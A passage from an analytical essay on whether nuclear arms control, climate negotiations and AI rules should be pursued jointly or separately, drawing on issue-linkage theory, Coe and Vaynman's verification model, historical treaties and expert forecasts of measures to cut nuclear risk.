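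The Bulletin's board blames one failure of leadership for all the dangers. If it is right, more cooperative governments would make agreement easier in every field, while separate negotiations would leave the underlying cause in place. Some opponents of arms control also think the outcome depends on the underlying politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the idea that adversaries with hostile aims will limit the weapons they consider critical to those aims. The board and the institute recommend very different policies, but both doubt that a treaty can achieve much while the underlying political conflict continues.

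Shared variables are another reason for joint action. Kempkey and colleagues argue that a variable in several routes to catastrophe, such as norm erosion or the time leaders have to decide, is a higher priority, other things being equal, because changing it would affect all those routes. That is a good reason to look at such variables first, but other things are seldom equal. For example, a government may find it much easier to install a hotline than to restore respect for sovereignty.

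General resilience is the most practical form of joint action. Food reserves help after a drought, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, so a government can justify them without knowing which is most likely. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) makes a similar point about asteroid impacts, which could cool the planet much as a nuclear winter or a huge eruption would. It finds that the rules on global catastrophes are fragmented and that no central body coordinates the response, and it calls for research to identify policies that address several risks at once. It also warns that international bodies already lack money and staff, and that poorer countries struggle to take part in so many forums. A new body covering every risk could make both problems worse.

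Joint action makes the most sense between closely related fields. Wan (2026), in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, complains that diplomats discuss nuclear weapons, cyber operations and outer space in separate forums, although one attack can involve all three. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. If Russia had believed that the West was deliberately trying to weaken its nuclear forces, the result could have been far worse. Wan proposes that states exchange views on which actions they consider escalatory, and that they discuss the overlaps between these fields in existing UN talks. The proposal is convincing because the same military officers deal with all of these systems in a crisis, but that is not a reason to add climate change to the talks.

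### Did arms control and climate talks fail for the same reasons?

The best evidence for a common political cause is President Trump's order of 7 January 2026 that the United States leave 66 international organisations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers the UN climate convention, under which governments negotiate, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science. It also covers the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which governments report their weapons trade, and a centre in Ukraine that Western governments founded in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. The White House complained that many of the 66 bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump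 orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

The United States therefore withdrew from both climate and arms institutions on the same day and for the same reasons. But the order did not include the institutions that matter most for weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the United States still took part in the NPT conference that April and May. The administration's hostility to international bodies has done much more damage to climate agreements than to the main weapons treaties.

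The United States left the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own emissions targets, on 27 January 2026. It is due to leave the wider climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In October the UN estimated that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if the remaining countries kept their pledges. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports that this is 0.3°C higher than a comparable estimate from the year before, while Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) puts the increase at 0.1°C. Both hold the United States partly responsible.

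The UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey (COP31) ended on 22 November, two days late. It was the first since 2009 without an overall political agreement. According to the European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels. More than 130 parties, including the European Union and Britain, then refused to adopt a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU instead. They write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU had threatened to walk out over fossil fuels. In both accounts, the dispute was over fossil fuels.

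Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that the United States sent no delegation for the second year running. Its absence probably removed some pressure on the oil exporters, although a delegation from this administration might well have sided with them.

Arms control broke down for different reasons. Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key reasons New START had no successor. The NPT conference failed mainly over Iran. Saudi Arabia's oil income did not contribute to either failure, nor did China's missile silos affect the climate talks in Antalya.

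The NPT conference, the November meeting on autonomous weapons and the climate summit all worked by consensus, and the summit's collapse has led to more calls for voting. Voting might help on climate, where a large majority can make progress without the oil exporters, but outvoting Russia would not make it give up any missiles.

Poor relations between the great powers did not prevent every agreement, at least in 2023, which suggests that one political condition does not decide everything. Russia suspended its participation in New START that February. In December, with the war in Ukraine still going on, countries at the climate summit in Dubai agreed for the first time on a "transition away from fossil fuels".

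A change of government in Washington could still affect both fields. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and some delegates in Antalya were already hoping that a Democratic president would bring the United States back after 2028. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by making rivals less certain of what to expect. American politics is therefore a shared cause of some importance, but a joint treaty could not address it.

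### The case for separate talks

The countries that matter differ from one threat to the next. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons but produce a small share of the world's emissions. Saudi Arabia has no nuclear weapons but was central to the deadlock in Antalya. Much of the knowledge about AI belongs to private companies, which cannot sign treaties. If one negotiation included all of them, each could block some part of it.

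The timescales differ too. A hotline can work within months, while emissions cuts take about two decades to make a clear difference to global temperature. A rule that names a particular kind of AI system may be out of date before a climate target falls due. Verification also differs. Analysts can count missile silos from satellite images and estimate carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from national fuel statistics, but neither method shows what software a command centre is running.

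A package can also stall on its hardest item. Suppose each of three agreements has an independent 40 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent if they are negotiated separately, but a package that requires all three has only a 6.4 percent chance. The package would need a 40 percent chance, about six times as high, to produce as many agreements on average as separate talks.

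That comparison assumes the talks are independent. If the same political condition decided the outcome of all three, they would succeed or fail together, and combining them in a package would lose nothing. The case for a package is stronger the more the failures have in common, but the failures of 2026 had too little in common to justify one.

Climate negotiators have recently had more success with smaller measures than with comprehensive agreements. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes many items that the summit adopted after the overall agreement had collapsed, though some were limited or procedural. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary target for electricity to supply 35 percent of final energy use by 2035. These measures are poor substitutes for a promise to stop burning coal, but some might not exist if everything had depended on the overall agreement.

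### Issue linkage

**Issue linkage** means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Tollison and Willett (1979) distinguish two reasons for it in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. A government may use its power in one field to extract concessions in another, as President Nixon did when he linked the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports. Linkage can also make both sides better off. If a missile deal benefits one country by 3 units and harms its rival by 1, the rival will refuse it. If a technology deal has the opposite effects, the first country will refuse it. Together, the deals benefit each country by 2 units, so both can accept them.

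Linkage can also help to enforce agreements. In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo notes that no world police force makes governments keep their promises. They keep them because they would lose future cooperation if they cheated. Suppose a country would gain 2 by cheating on one deal but lose future cooperation worth 5, and would gain 4 by cheating on another but lose cooperation worth 3. It would keep the first deal and break the second. If cheating on either deal ended both, the country would gain at most 6 and lose 8, so it would keep both. The first deal is worth more than is needed to prevent cheating on it, and linkage uses the excess to deter cheating on the second.

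In Spagnolo's model, linkage works even better when the issues are substitutes, meaning roughly that losing both agreements at once hurts more than the sum of losing each one alone. It works worse when they are complements. Threats that multiply fit the description of substitutes. In the nuclear crisis example, halving both factors would cut the risk from 6 to 1.5 percent. Losing one of the two agreements would then raise it by 1.5 percentage points, but losing both would raise it by 4.5. Compounding is therefore an argument for linkage that the Bulletin's board could use.

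The threat would be hard to carry out. A government that answered a missile violation by abandoning its climate targets would harm itself and every country that had done nothing wrong. It also could not single out the violator, because nobody can withhold a stable climate from one country. Trade, money and technology are much better leverage, since a government can deny them to specific countries.

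The evidence that linking issues helps negotiations comes mostly from closely related subjects. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Linking farm goods to industrial goods within a formal institution encouraged both to open their farm markets, partly because it gave industrial exporters a reason to argue against the farmers. Missiles and emissions have no obvious lobby in common. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models trade and pollution and finds that a formal requirement to negotiate on both together can help cooperation, make no difference or make it harder, depending on the case. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, add that even early advocates of linkage recognised the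 extra cost of negotiating.

### Why arms control is rare

Climate disputes do little to explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree more often to build fewer weapons, since two rivals that both build them often end up about where they started, only poorer, and an agreement should benefit both. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, leaves open why a state would refuse to let inspectors go anywhere they liked, which could dispel that fear.

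Their answer is that inspections reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches it. The first state keeps its promise without cheating in secret if:

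δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance of detecting it if it has not yet succeeded, and S is the total benefit of the agreement. W is what the cheater can expect once it has the new weapons, V is what it can expect if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of the programme, and δ is a discount for delay. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of discovery, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

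With invented values of 10 percent for λ, 10 for S, 60 for W − V and 1 for k, and with the discount ignored, the temptation is 5 and the agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least 44 percent. If any inspection that gives more than a 30 percent chance of detection would also expose the state to attack, there will be no agreement, however much both sides want one.

Linking the agreement to another deal could help. If that deal doubled the benefit S to 20, the required chance of detection would fall to 17 percent, so less intrusive inspections would be enough. But the added benefit must be something the cheater would lose, which again favours trade or technology over a safer climate.

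Coe and Vaynman test their theory on cases that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. The theory explains these choices well, but Coe and Vaynman probably understate the role of domestic politics, which they think hinders arms control mainly because adequate inspections are so hard to accept.

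The theory is discouraging for AI, because nuclear powers have strong reasons to keep inspectors away from the software in their command systems. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further dilemma, in which states want to restrain a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. Few technologies have more civilian uses than AI. Solving global warming first would not reduce any of these obstacles.

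### Four cases

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Earlier talks on banning all tests had stalled over underground tests, because verifying a ban on them required inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Once the negotiators left underground tests out, they finished the treaty in ten days. Khrushchev had also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc, but he did not insist on it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout even though the Cold War continued. Leaving out underground tests was still a serious drawback, because the two superpowers went on to conduct most of their nuclear tests underground.

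The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members to comply. This was linkage, but to trade and money, which governments can withhold. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty slowed global warming as well. It had unusual advantages, because only a few companies made the chemicals and they soon had substitutes to sell. Washington and Moscow also agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, but the timing is weak evidence of a common political cause, because the main dispute over ozone was between the United States and western Europe, which were allies.

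New START is the clearest case of a nuclear threat being addressed separately from other disputes. American and Russian negotiators began work in 2009, less than a year after Russia invaded Georgia, and the two presidents signed the treaty in April 2010. The negotiators left out short-range nuclear weapons and did not try to settle the dispute over missile defence. The treaty survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. In 2021 President Biden extended it for five years without conditions, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to wider talks, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Without the extension, the treaty's limits would have lapsed a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

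Arms control stayed separate from other disputes only as long as both sides wanted it to. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START's inspections and data exchanges, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes as the treaty's transparency process. President Putin cited Western support for Ukraine and said it was absurd to admit American inspectors while the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases.

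Putin was using the treaty as leverage, but his complaint also fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because what inspectors learn about a base is more dangerous in wartime. Either way, a dispute about one subject damaged an agreement about another. Yet Russia said it would respect the limits on warheads until the treaty expired, so the two governments did not lose all of the treaty's benefits at once. If the treaty had also covered trade or climate, Russia would have had more to lose by suspending it, but a suspension would also have done more harm to everyone else.

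### Reducing nuclear risk through talks on AI

In November 2026 Perry World House proposed a more modest connection, a new project that will look for agreements on AI that also reduce nuclear risk. It aims to "piggyback" on governments' concern about AI while traditional arms control is stalled. The institute doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three large nuclear powers, and thinks the powers' underlying disputes probably cannot be resolved for now. It pays special attention to China's thinking so that the project's proposals can win Beijing's support.

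This differs from linkage in the strict sense, since no agreement would depend on another. AI would be a subject the nuclear powers are still willing to talk about. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi is a small example. Public concern is also growing. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, met in Rome in July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear war, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026).

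According to Perry World House, governments negotiating over AI have to find common interests, trust one another to comply and win support at home, as in any arms negotiation. AI adds rapid technical change, the involvement of private companies, and a wish to keep options open while the technology is new. The institute thinks people often exaggerate these extra problems. Armies absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. Companies developed much of the technology, so some standards and testing methods are already public, and governments could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

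The point about public standards is good because such standards ease the conflict between transparency and security. The point about slow armies is weaker, given how quickly the Pentagon's targeting software spread. Momentum may also matter less than the institute hopes, because the same concern about AI did not persuade Russia or the United States to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The proposal is worth trying mainly because it does not require anyone to settle the war in Ukraine first, and no existing treaty would collapse if the talks failed.

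### What nuclear measures alone might achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to estimate how much governments could reduce nuclear risk without solving other problems. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 at 5 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Ten million people are about 0.1 percent of humanity, far fewer than would die in a global catastrophe.

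The participants then estimated how much each of six measures would reduce that risk, and how likely governments were to adopt it if they had to decide within about three years. The table gives their median answers.

| Measure | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear powers | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
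| Reviews to prevent accidental nuclear use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the test-ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| No sole authority for the US president to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

If these estimates are even roughly right, premise (6) is wrong about nuclear weapons. None of the six measures involves emissions, and only one concerns AI, yet together they would halve the risk. Multiplying the experts' six separate estimates would give a cut of about 65 percent, so the experts seem to think the measures overlap. For example, a hotline and a safety review might both prevent the same false alarm from starting a war.

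The low chances of adoption are less encouraging. A 25 percent cut with a 15 percent chance of happening is an expected cut of less than 4 percent. AI risk assessment scores slightly higher on this rough measure, at 4 percent, which gives some support to Perry World House's choice of subject. Experts thought that giving $500 million to a group campaigning for the crisis network would raise the network's chance of adoption from 15 to 25 percent.

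Political events had larger estimated effects than any of the measures. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Preventing such a war would therefore do more good than a hotline, but it is unclear how to prevent one. The median participant thought that summits between rivals would not change the risk. That counts against relying on a general improvement in relations, although summits often don't indicate that relations have improved.

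Nobody can check these forecasts against past nuclear wars, and the fivefold gap between the two groups shows how uncertain the forecasts are. Most participants lived in the United States or western Europe, with a sizeable group from South Asia and very few from Russia's neighbourhood or East Asia. They also answered before New START expired. In a later article, the researchers again rank a crisis network first. They presented that article at a Harvard seminar described in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*.

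The reviews to prevent accidents may be the most useful measure while relations are bad, because each government can review its own sensors, software and launch procedures without a treaty, inspections or other countries' consent. The survey assumed that all nine nuclear powers would take part, but some participants doubted that Israel or North Korea would.
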